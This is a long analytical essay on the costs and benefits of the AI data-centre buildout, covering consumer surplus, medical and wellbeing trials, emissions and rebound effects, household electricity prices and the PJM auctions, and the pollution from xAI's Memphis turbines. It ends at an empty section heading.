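Consumer surplus, the gap between what something is worth to people and what they pay, is hard to observe when the product is free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) by offering people a choice between keeping the tools and giving them up for a month in return for money. Users wanted about $98 on average to give them up. Multiplied by 12 months and roughly 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what the companies earned from these products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026, around half a percent of American GDP.

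People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so someone who asks for $98 might refuse to pay $20. A few very high answers can also pull up the average. Some of the value comes from using AI at work and may already be counted in GDP through wages and profits. The method also leaves out people who lose from AI, such as an illustrator whose customers now use a free image generator.

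Another problem is that each person imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student may want a lot of money to stop using it because her classmates would get ahead of her. In a 2023 study of social media, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would on average pay $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Chatbots are probably more useful than TikTok, but where people use them to compete for grades or jobs, some of the measured surplus may reflect a wish not to fall behind other users.

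The surplus is still a better guide to welfare than the quantity of AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. Output grew faster because the same money buys far better answers each year. But people ask their most valuable questions first, so having 20 times as many answers doesn't make them 20 times better off. The two surplus estimates, from 2024 and early 2026, differ by less than a factor of two.

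### Medicine and science

A better diagnosis or a new drug could be worth more than all of this. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These scientists are getting ideas faster than they can test them, as the models with weak links would predict.

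Seven hours a week is a large saving if the scientists are right, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but scientists' estimates of the hours saved may be no more accurate than the programmers' were. Even if scientists do save that time, several more steps are needed to produce a treatment that works.

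In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors diagnosed the same simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The emergency-case result matters more for everyday care, because most patients do not have the rare conditions that appear in journals.

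A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it and a treatment exists. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues tested an AI assistant across almost 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so detecting an effect on health would take an even larger study.

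The Swedish MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, comes closer to a measured gain in health. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In the results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The lower rate suggests that screening with AI caught more cancers early, although the trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse and did not measure deaths. The AI also greatly reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read. Such a system needs very little compute compared with a large language model, so its success is weak evidence for building giant data centres.

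### How chatbots affect their users

Randomised trials of chatbots have produced mixed results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a therapy chatbot for four weeks with adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 210 participants, staff watched the conversations for safety, and the people on the waiting list knew they were getting no treatment.

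General chatbots have done less well. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had about 2,300 British adults talk to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and others discussed their hobbies. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) reports that 75% of those who got personal advice said they had followed it. Two to three weeks later, the advice group's wellbeing was no higher than the hobby group's.

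*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) followed 981 people through four weeks of daily ChatGPT use. People who used it more were lonelier and saw less of others. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also cannot show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without, because everyone in it had one. All three trials lasted only weeks and tested models that companies have since replaced.

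The wider literature is also inconclusive. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which about half the studies viewed AI's effect on wellbeing positively and half viewed it negatively. The positive findings were mostly about income, health and mental abilities, while the negative findings were mostly about inequality, relationships and employment.

Work affects wellbeing through more than pay. O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of 417 occupations suggests that AI now threatens satisfying jobs more than earlier automation did. It rates each job by averaging measures of satisfaction and meaning from Payscale, a salary website. For earlier automation, it uses Frey and Osborne's estimates of whether a machine could take over a whole occupation, while for AI it uses Eloundou and colleagues' estimates of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up substantially. A therapist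 whose software writes up her notes counts as exposed on the AI measure, though her job may have become more enjoyable. The finding is a good reason to watch what happens to teachers and therapists, but it does not show that their work is getting worse. GDP would not reflect work becoming better or worse to do unless the change affected pay or output.

### When a boom builds too much

Even a useful technology can attract too much investment. American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed at the time. Many went bankrupt, but the cable carried internet traffic for decades.

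AI chips lose value faster than cable. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips that last four years and $1 billion on a building that lasts 20, and needs a return of 8% a year. The chips must earn about $300 million a year after running costs, and the building about $100 million. If customers arrive two years late, the chips have lost half their useful life and the building only a tenth. After a crash, the buildings, power lines and cooling would still be useful, but much of the computing equipment would soon be obsolete.

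There is little sign of a glut of computing capacity yet. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker, though he expects the AI bubble to burst. Carollo and colleagues find that rising prices for memory chips and software have pushed up overall inflation. But many of the buyers are AI companies spending investors' money in the hope of later sales, so high prices today do not prove that people will want all this capacity in 2029.

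*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that gains on tasks do not automatically become profits. Competition may pass them on to customers as lower prices. That would be bad for shareholders but good for everyone else, so a fall in AI share prices would not show that the buildout had been a waste. Any waste would consist of labour, materials and power that could have produced something more useful. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, American home building fell by 3.3% while data centre construction boomed. High interest rates also discourage home building, and economists disagree about how much AI borrowing has raised rates.

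### What the next data centre adds

Nearly all the benefits in this section come from AI as a whole, but a decision to build should depend on what one more data centre would add. Suppose four data centres cost $10 billion each. The first handles the most valuable work and brings $60 billion in benefits, and each later one brings half as much as the one before. Together they bring $112.5 billion, an average of about $28 billion each. But the fourth brings only $7.5 billion, less than it cost, so society would have been better off without it.

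The consumer surplus estimates measure what people would want in return for losing AI altogether, which is different from what they would lose if a company built one data centre fewer. They would keep their chatbots and perhaps wait a little longer for an answer or get a slightly weaker model. Similarly, doctors could use a system like Microsoft's on chips that already exist.

It is uncertain whether each data centre adds less than the last. More compute might produce a model that can do something entirely new, such as design a vaccine unaided, and the gain could exceed all earlier gains. If advances in AI speed up further AI research, extra compute now would also bring later discoveries sooner. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) treats whether returns diminish for individual firms as an open empirical question, and cites theoretical reasons to expect that they do. Supporters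 expect the largest models to bring the greatest benefits, but safety researchers also expect them to pose the greatest dangers.

Market prices offer some evidence of whether another data centre is worth building. If its owner can rent out the chips for more than they cost to buy and run, customers value using them at least as much as the rent they pay. Society may gain more than that if the chips help scientists make discoveries everyone can use, or less if they help two retailers outbid each other for the same advertising space. The rent also leaves out any costs to people who neither own nor use the data centre.

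## Whether compute can keep growing within environmental limits

Emissions from a gas turbine powering a data centre in Texas contribute to climate change worldwide, whereas local air pollution, water use and electricity bills mainly affect people nearby. How serious the emissions are depends on whether clean energy can grow faster than demand for computing. Economists have long studied the same question for whole economies.

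### Growth and environmental damage in rich countries

Decoupling means GDP grows faster than environmental damage. It is relative if the damage still rises, and absolute if the damage falls. Only absolute decoupling can bring a growing economy back below a limit it has already crossed. Supporters of green growth think rich countries can do this fast enough, but degrowth advocates doubt it.

In 2026 Dancer, Miller and Burgess, in *Developed economies are growing while reducing their environmental impacts*, tested 144 countries on nine measures, with data from as early as 1960 up to 2023. To pass their test for absolute decoupling, a country's damage must peak before its GDP does, fall by more than the usual scatter in the data, keep falling in most years and regain no more than about 30% of the fall. Parrique goes through their results for high-income countries in his reply to Burn-Murdoch:

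| Measure | Trend in high-income countries | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Fell | Cheap filters and easily enforced rules did most of the work |
| Carbon dioxide (CO₂) | Fell | Only about 0.8% a year over the past decade |
| Farmland | Fell | Some production moved to middle-income countries |
| Wild fish catch | Fell by over 40% from the mid-1980s | Fish farms replaced much of it |
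| Phosphorus fertiliser | Fell | Soils still held phosphorus from earlier years |
| Energy | No clear fall | Grew very slowly, if at all |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | No clear fall | Grew very slowly, if at all |
| Raw materials | No clear fall | About 24 tonnes per person, against a suggested limit of 8–14 |
| Wild animal numbers | Still declining | Data cover world regions, not single countries |

The figures for CO₂ and raw materials cover the production of imports, so a country cannot improve them by closing a steelworks and buying the steel abroad. The farmland figures don't, so they can't show how much of the fall in farmland came from moving production to countries such as Brazil.

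Parrique considers sulphur dioxide the only unqualified success. He also correctly points out that material footprints have not decoupled from growth, although Burn-Murdoch's column cites this study as evidence that they have. But he understates the result for CO₂, which matters most for data centres and which fell even with imports counted. He adds that 60% of all reductions in fossil CO₂ since 1820 happened during recessions. For most of that period nobody was trying to cut CO₂, so almost nothing except a recession could reduce it. That history is a poor guide to what climate policy and cheap solar power can do.

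His stronger objection is that CO₂ is falling too slowly. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, looked at 36 rich countries between 2013 and 2019 and found 11 where emissions, including those from imports, fell while GDP rose every year. The cuts averaged 1.6% a year. They then gave each country a share, based on its population, of the CO₂ the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries would have had to reach cuts of 30% a year by 2025. At their actual pace, a 95% cut would take 223 years on average.

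Growth itself accounts for little of that gap. If GDP grows at rate g and emissions per unit of GDP fall at rate d, total emissions fall at the rate m given by

1 − m = (1 + g)(1 − d).

To cut emissions by 30% in a year, a country growing at 2% must lower its emissions per unit of GDP by 31.4%. The required reduction is 30% with no growth and 27.8% if GDP shrinks by 3%. In every case, nearly all of the cut has to come from cleaner production. Degrowth advocates can answer that they would shrink the dirtiest activities first, such as flights and beef, so emissions would fall faster than GDP. Growth also matters more for smaller cuts. If the target is 5% a year, growth of 2% raises the required reduction in emissions per unit of GDP from 5% to 6.9%.

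Supporters of green growth reply that government action and the falling cost of clean energy can quicken the pace. An analysis quoted in HumanProgress' *Global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* counts 43 countries with absolute decoupling between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris climate agreement. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the emissions that rich countries "export" to poorer ones have declined since about 2005. The European Union's emissions in 2023 were 37% below their 1990 level, while GDP was about 70% higher, according to the World Economic Forum's *How ‘crocodile economics’ is proving growth and climate action can thrive together* (2025). Emissions fell by an average of only 1.4% a year over that period, but by 9% in 2023 alone.

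Britain has made a large and lasting cut in the emissions from its electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) reports that they fell from 419 to 124 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour in a decade, or about 11% a year, as Britain gave up coal and more than doubled its renewable generation. Britain's total emissions fell by only 3.1% a year in the period Vogel and Hickel studied, because cars, boilers and imported goods are harder to clean up. The green-growth reply is therefore strongest for electricity, which powers data centres.

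### Electricity and emissions from data centres

The IEA now projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about twice the 2025 figure and slightly more than the 950 terawatt-hours it projected in April. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period.

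The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world electricity use will rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. That two-year increase is about four times what data centres are expected to add in five years. In the United States, however, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) projects that data centres' share of electricity use will grow from about 5% in 2025 to between 9% and 17% in 2030.

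Generating electricity for data centres emits around 180 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, or about 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes from burning fuel worldwide. *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, from Eco-Business, reports that the IEA expects this to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, only around 2% of emissions from electricity. Supporters of the buildout can fairly say that shutting every data centre would do little for the climate. Critics can answer that the world needs emissions to fall quickly, and that every growing source leaves less room for emissions from steel, farming and aviation, which are hard to cut.

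These totals include email, banking and video streaming. Xie and colleagues tried to isolate AI's share by compiling an inventory of 9,946 data centres and looking for signs of AI use, such as liquid cooling and very dense racks. They estimate that AI sites emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies, as their electricity use grows from 57 to about 250 terawatt-hours. If power grids follow a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, the 2030 figure is 48.3 million, or 2.4 times the 2024 level. The true figures may be higher, because companies disclose little and some AI sites probably look like ordinary ones.

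Xie and colleagues' most important finding is that gas turbines at data centres can offset much of the emissions cut from a cleaner grid. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in rich countries, while companies can install turbines within weeks. The researchers expect on-site generation, most of it from gas, to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI sites by 2030. In Texas, AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes that year if the grid stayed as it was in 2024. Cleaner grid power would reduce that to 10 million, but on-site gas would raise it again to 16 million. A cleaner grid does not cut emissions from a site that runs on its own turbines. It could do so later if the owner connected the site to the grid and kept the turbines for emergencies, as the researchers recommend.

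### Emissions from making the hardware

Making chips and servers and building data centres also emits CO₂. Wim Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist, adds these emissions to those from the electricity used to run them. His paper *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* (2026) summarises a model in which companies replace servers every three years and the world's electricity gets about 2.5% cleaner each year.

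Vanderbauwhede applied it to growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) describes the IEA's four scenarios. Demand grows slowly in "Headwinds", quickly in "Lift-Off" and at a rate between the two in "Base". "High Efficiency" meets the same demand as Base with less energy. In Vanderbauwhede's results, emissions rise from about 150 million tonnes in 2020 to between 350 and 1,250 million in 2035. Electricity use in Lift-Off reaches about 1,750 terawatt-hours by then. If the world's average emissions per kilowatt-hour fall at the rate he uses, generating that electricity would emit roughly 620 million tonnes, so about half of the highest estimate comes from manufacturing.

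In his worst case, AI data centres use up the entire global CO₂ budget by 2040. None of the IEA scenarios comes close, since 1,250 million tonnes is under 4% of today's emissions from burning fuel. The worst case must therefore rest on the much faster growth in McKinsey's scenarios. It shows what would happen if companies achieved their ambitions while the power supply was slow to get cleaner, and is not a forecast of what they will build. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central projection for 2030 close to last year's because turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips are in short supply.

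Two features of the model probably make AI look worse. Its IEA-based figures start from about 250 terawatt-hours in 2020, before generative AI became popular, so they cover ordinary data centres too. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) also uses data centres as a stand-in for the AI sector, starting at 220 million tonnes. Vanderbauwhede also assumes that data centres use electricity as dirty as the world average. Xie and colleagues project that AI sites will emit about 275 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2030, compared with a world average of 460–480 grams in 2024.

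His point about manufacturing is stronger. If servers lasted six years instead of three, a data centre of constant size would need half as many new ones each year. But in a fast-growing industry most new servers are additions rather than replacements, so longer lifetimes would save much less. Manufacturing also matters more as electricity gets cleaner, because a wind farm in Texas doesn't reduce the emissions of a chip factory in Taiwan. The insurer Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* finds that manufacturing would approach half of AI's total emissions by 2030 if power grids were cleaned up rapidly.

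### Planned gas plants in the United States

Much larger figures come from adding up what American developers have proposed. Energy commentator Chris Nelder collects several in *Data Center Emissions* (2026). He cites a Bloomberg analysis of 99 gas plants planned for data-centre sites, with a combined capacity of 126 gigawatts. The plants would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO₂ a year if run at normal rates, raising emissions from American power generation by about a fifth. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, counts 189 gigawatts of such plants. Scaling Bloomberg's estimate up to that total gives about 477 million tonnes, slightly more than Nelder's own figure of 447 million. The highest estimate he gives is 662 million, or 45% of the American power industry's emissions.

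Many of these plants will not be built. A company looking for the best deal may propose the same data centre in several places, and Nelder acknowledges that this has filled the lists with "phantom projects". The gas plants alone total 126 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the capacity that Xie and colleagues expect all the world's AI data centres to have in 2030. If developers built a third of the 189 gigawatts, emissions would rise by about 160 million tonnes a year.

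That would still nearly double what the world's data centres emit now. A gas plant can also run for decades, long after the chips it was built for are obsolete. Nelder worries that on-site plants mostly escape the utility regulators who might otherwise insist on cleaner power. The proposals are good evidence of what companies will do if nobody speeds up grid connections, but they don't reliably indicate how much the companies will emit.

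### Efficiency and the rebound effect

AI models need less energy per task every year, as AI companies often point out. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* confirms this and describes the improvement as faster than any in the history of energy. It still projects that total use will rise, because more people are using AI and agents need more energy than chats.

The rebound effect makes this less strange than it sounds. Suppose a technology becomes more efficient by a factor e, so that each task takes 1/e of the energy, and the price of a task falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is s, people will buy e^s times as many tasks. Total energy use is then multiplied by e^s × 1/e, or

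e^(s − 1).

If efficiency improves fourfold, the result depends on s as follows:

| Elasticity s | Number of tasks | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | Falls by half |
| 1 | Rises fourfold | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Rises eightfold | Doubles |

When s is above 1, efficiency raises total energy use. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed it in Britain's use of coal in the nineteenth century. Even researchers who study computing within ecological limits often overlook it. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (Nylund, Husom and Prillard, 2026) finds that about 60% of the papers at the field's main workshop mention efficiency, but only about 20% also mention rebound.

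In AI's recent growth, s appears to be above 1. Epoch AI's figures show that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but together they suggest that computation per kilowatt-hour improved about 1.7-fold. Computation per dollar improves at about the same rate, so the formula roughly applies and gives an s of about 1.7.

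This does not prove that efficiency caused the extra energy use, because s will be above 1 in any year when efficiency and energy use both rise, whatever the reason. AI also became more useful, and investors paid for data centres ahead of demand. The same 50% rise would follow if s were only 0.7 and these other changes raised demand by about 77% at any given price. In that case, electricity use would have grown faster without the efficiency gains.

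The formula also assumes that the whole price falls along with energy use. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running AI and the other costs stay the same, a fourfold gain in energy efficiency lowers the price by only 7.5%. Even if s is 1.5, people would then buy just 12% more, and energy use would fall by 72%. Better cooling is closer to this case, so it will probably save energy. A new generation of chips that makes computation much cheaper is more likely to increase energy use, unless a tax or cap limits it.

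AI's electricity use cannot keep growing at 50% a year for long. Starting from 250 terawatt-hours in 2030, it would match the whole world's 2025 electricity use in about 12 years. At the slower pace of the IEA's projection, a tripling in five years, that would take a little over 20 years. Compute could keep growing after its power supply stopped growing, but only as fast as chips became more efficient. If chips did 40% more calculations per kilowatt-hour each year, the same electricity would support about 29 times as much compute after a decade. An environmental limit on power would therefore end the present boom but not progress in AI, though making the replacement chips would still cause emissions.

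### Emissions avoided and enabled elsewhere

AI's effects on emissions in the rest of the economy could easily be larger than its own emissions. It can forecast wind and sunshine so that grids need less backup power, cut waste in aluminium smelting and control the heating and cooling of buildings. It can also make driving, deliveries and oil extraction cheaper, which encourages more of them.

In *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, Wilson, Krey and colleagues compared futures in which digital technology, including AI, helps or hinders climate goals. In the most harmful future, the world needs roughly twice as much electricity in 2050 as in the most helpful one. The largest difference in emissions comes from transport. Digital platforms can make shared electric vehicles convenient, or make private car journeys so cheap and easy that people abandon buses and bicycles.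 In eastern Europe, for example, lorries use between 17% less and 17% more energy in 2050 than in the reference case. Savings in industry are smaller, at under 5% for aluminium smelting in North America.

These percentages are mostly assumptions the researchers put into the model, so they show how much is at stake but not which future is more likely. Wilson and colleagues warn that people generally use the gains from digital technology to save time rather than energy. They also fault the IEA's collection of AI applications for relying on examples from industry and largely ignoring the extra demand these applications create.

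Oil and gas production is the usual example of how AI enables emissions, because companies use AI to find and extract more of both. Wilson and colleagues tested a 10% fall in the cost of extracting unconventional oil and gas, together with slightly larger conventional reserves, and found only marginal effects up to 2050. This is somewhat reassuring, although AI might cut costs by more than 10%. Counting all the oil from AI-assisted wells gives a much larger figure, but it ignores the cuts other producers may make when prices fall. For example, if AI helps one company pump an extra 100,000 barrels a day, the price falls a little and other producers may cut back by 60,000, so the world would burn 40,000 more barrels a day.

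Estimates of avoided emissions need the same correction. If AI cuts a factory's energy use by 10% but ordinary software would have cut it by 7%, only 3 percentage points of the reduction are due to AI. Avoided emissions also fall as the electricity grid gets cleaner. For a British office saving a million kilowatt-hours a year, they would have fallen from 419 tonnes of CO₂ a year to 124 over the decade in which the country cleaned up its grid. Many of the savings from AI need only small, specialised models, so they do little to justify the largest data centres.

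Even the emissions from a data centre's own electricity depend on what would have happened without it. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) distinguishes the grid's average emissions from its marginal emissions, which are caused by one more unit of demand. Generating a terawatt-hour emits about 470,000 tonnes of CO₂ at the world average. The marginal figure can be close to zero when wind and solar farms are producing more than anyone needs, and much higher when a coal plant has to run longer. A company's contract to buy wind power adds clean power if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. If the farm already existed, its other customers may have to use more gas.

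AI could also raise emissions by increasing GDP. If it made the world economy 1.5% larger and emissions rose in proportion, that would add about 525 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. Few of AI's supporters count these emissions. But a fall of about 1.5% in emissions per unit of GDP would cancel the increase, and between 2013 and 2019 Britain took a little over three months on average to achieve a fall of that size.

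## Who pays for the buildout and who gains from it

Apart from its effects on the climate, a data centre mainly helps or harms particular groups of people, many of whom never chose to deal with an AI company. They include people who share its power grid or live beside its turbines, governments that tax it, and people who do work that AI can also do.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

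American regulators set many electricity prices by working out how much money a utility needs. They multiply the value of its power lines and other equipment by an allowed rate of return, then add running costs such as fuel. They divide the total among households, shops and factories, as Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026) explains. If the total cost is C and customers buy Q units of electricity, the average price is C/Q. A data centre that adds cost c and buys q units changes the average price to

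(C + c) / (Q + q).

A new data centre lowers the average price of electricity if supplying it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the utility's current average, and raises the price if it costs more. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion to supply 10 terawatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data centre buys one more terawatt-hour. If supplying it costs $60 million, the average price falls to 9.6 cents. If it costs $150 million because the utility has to build new lines and power plants, the average price rises to 10.5 cents.

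Data centres can raise or lower household electricity bills. The Californian utility PG&E uses only about 45% of its grid's capacity, and one estimate is that each extra gigawatt of data centres would lower its customers' household bills by 1 to 2%. A utility whose grid is full has no spare capacity for data centres to use.

Households can also pay more even when the average price falls, if a data centre pays less than the cost of serving it. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities attract technology companies with special rates and use their monopolies to pass the cost of the discounts to the public. Many of the contracts that set these rates are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Utilities can also label a new transmission line a reliability upgrade and charge everyone for it. They earn a return on whatever they build,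 which gives them a reason to build too much. A power plant lasts 40 to 50 years, and if AI companies need less electricity than expected, the remaining customers may have to pay for the plant.

### What has happened to bills

Data centres' effect on electricity prices is hard to measure because companies tend to build where power is already cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford, in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, get around this by using a 1947 plan for America's interstate highways. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which mostly follow highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons unrelated to today's electricity prices. They find that doubling data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. They work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. Their method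 also fails if highways are linked to power prices in some other way. They allow for population and economic activity, but states with long highways may also have more room for cheap wind farms.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared utilities instead of states and found the opposite. When data centres arrived, average prices rose by 2.7% and household prices by 2.1%. The average rise was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports no increase at cooperatives, which belong to their customers. Prices rose less where the grid became more fully used, as the formula predicts.

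A third team, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the team's estimate that new data centres added $1.70 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That was about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025. The increase per unit of electricity was roughly three times as large for factories. The team found a discernible increase only from colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses, and not from the big technology companies' own sites. One of the team's three researchers was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026.

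All three estimates are small. At the July 2026 average household price of about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1% rise adds just under $4 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Meeks and colleagues' comparison is probably the better guide for a particular household, because utilities within a state charge different prices. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) made a finer comparison, between ZIP codes, and found a statistically insignificant increase of about $0.90 a month. But customers of the same utility usually pay the same rates whether they live near a data centre or far from one, so comparing them misses any increase they share.

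Wholesale prices, which suppliers pay to power plants, have risen more clearly. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centres had raised these prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025, and expect a national effect of 12.3% by 2028. The most expensive plant needed at any moment sets the price that all plants receive, so about half of the extra money goes to owners of cheaper plants whose costs have not changed. Retail prices can still fall if the cost of the grid is spread over enough new sales.

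The studies of retail prices mostly cover years when data centres were smaller and fewer, so they provide little evidence about 2030. Virginia's legislative auditor concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the industry was then paying its full share of costs. But it projected that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household bill by 2040.

### The PJM auctions

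The best evidence that households are paying for data centres comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 eastern states. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt-day was $28.92 for the year starting in mid-2024, $269.92 for the next, and between $325 and $334 for each of the three after that, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

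PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges in the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to existing and expected data centres. That is about $450 for every resident over four years, though businesses pay part of it. Utility Dive (2026) reports that this added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its supplier passed on the average cost, several times the national estimates.

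Much of this money pays to meet demand that does not exist yet. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites that had not been built, Utility Dive reports. Demand forecasts can also fall. PJM planned a separate purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply, but it may need as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their estimates, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

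The data center industry disputes how much it has raised electricity bills. Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026) reports that the industry commissioned a review from the consultancy E3, which stresses that storms, wildfires and ageing equipment also raise bills. But E3 attributes about half of PJM's early price jump to growing demand, close to the monitor's figure. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), whose firm sells a competitor to PJM's model, blame PJM's auction design and estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Growing demand and auction design can both be responsible, because a badly designed auction makes any rise in demand more expensive.

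Poorer households feel these increases most, since electricity takes a larger part of their income. About 24% of American households could not pay an electricity bill in full at some point in 2024. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* found that poorer rural households bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

More than 300 organisations have joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Anthropic has promised to cover price increases caused by its data centres. Neither commitment includes figures for customers' bills before and after. It is much harder for a company to repay 65 million people for the part of an auction price increase that it caused than to pay for a substation next to its data centre.

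### Air, water and noise: xAI in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. It stands near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a refinery, a steel mill and a gas power plant nearby. The grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, photographed 35 of them from the air in 2025. It estimated that each year they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

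TIME reported in 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site 79% higher than before xAI arrived. That increase is worrying, but satellites measure the whole column of air above a place, and peaks may be a poor guide to what residents breathe on an ordinary day. The city tested the air at ground level in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but the test was short and left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Nobody has yet shown how many people in Boxtown became ill because of the turbines, and that would be hard to do with so many other polluters nearby.

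xAI answered that the turbines were temporary and did not need permits during their first year. It also promised pollution controls that would make the site one of the cleanest of its kind. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines with such controls. If the controls work, they will remove most of the nitrogen oxides, but they do nothing about the months when the earlier turbines ran without them.

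*The Unpaid Toll* (2024), a study from Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, estimated that air pollution linked to data centres could cost Americans over $20 billion a year in health damage by 2030. The total includes pollution from distant power plants and backup generators as well as on-site turbines. The estimate comes from a model and depends heavily on how dirty the power supply is.

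Data centres' water use varies greatly by site. Virginia's auditor found that most data centres there use about as much water as a large office building, or less. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's supply in 2021. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds a lasting rise in withdrawals from public water supplies after data centres open. Whether this water use harms anyone depends mostly on how dry the place is.

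The noise comes from cooling fans and generators. The Virginia auditor found it too quiet to damage hearing, but it is low-pitched, constant and hard to block out. Some nearby residents say it has affected their health and sleep.

### Local taxes and jobs

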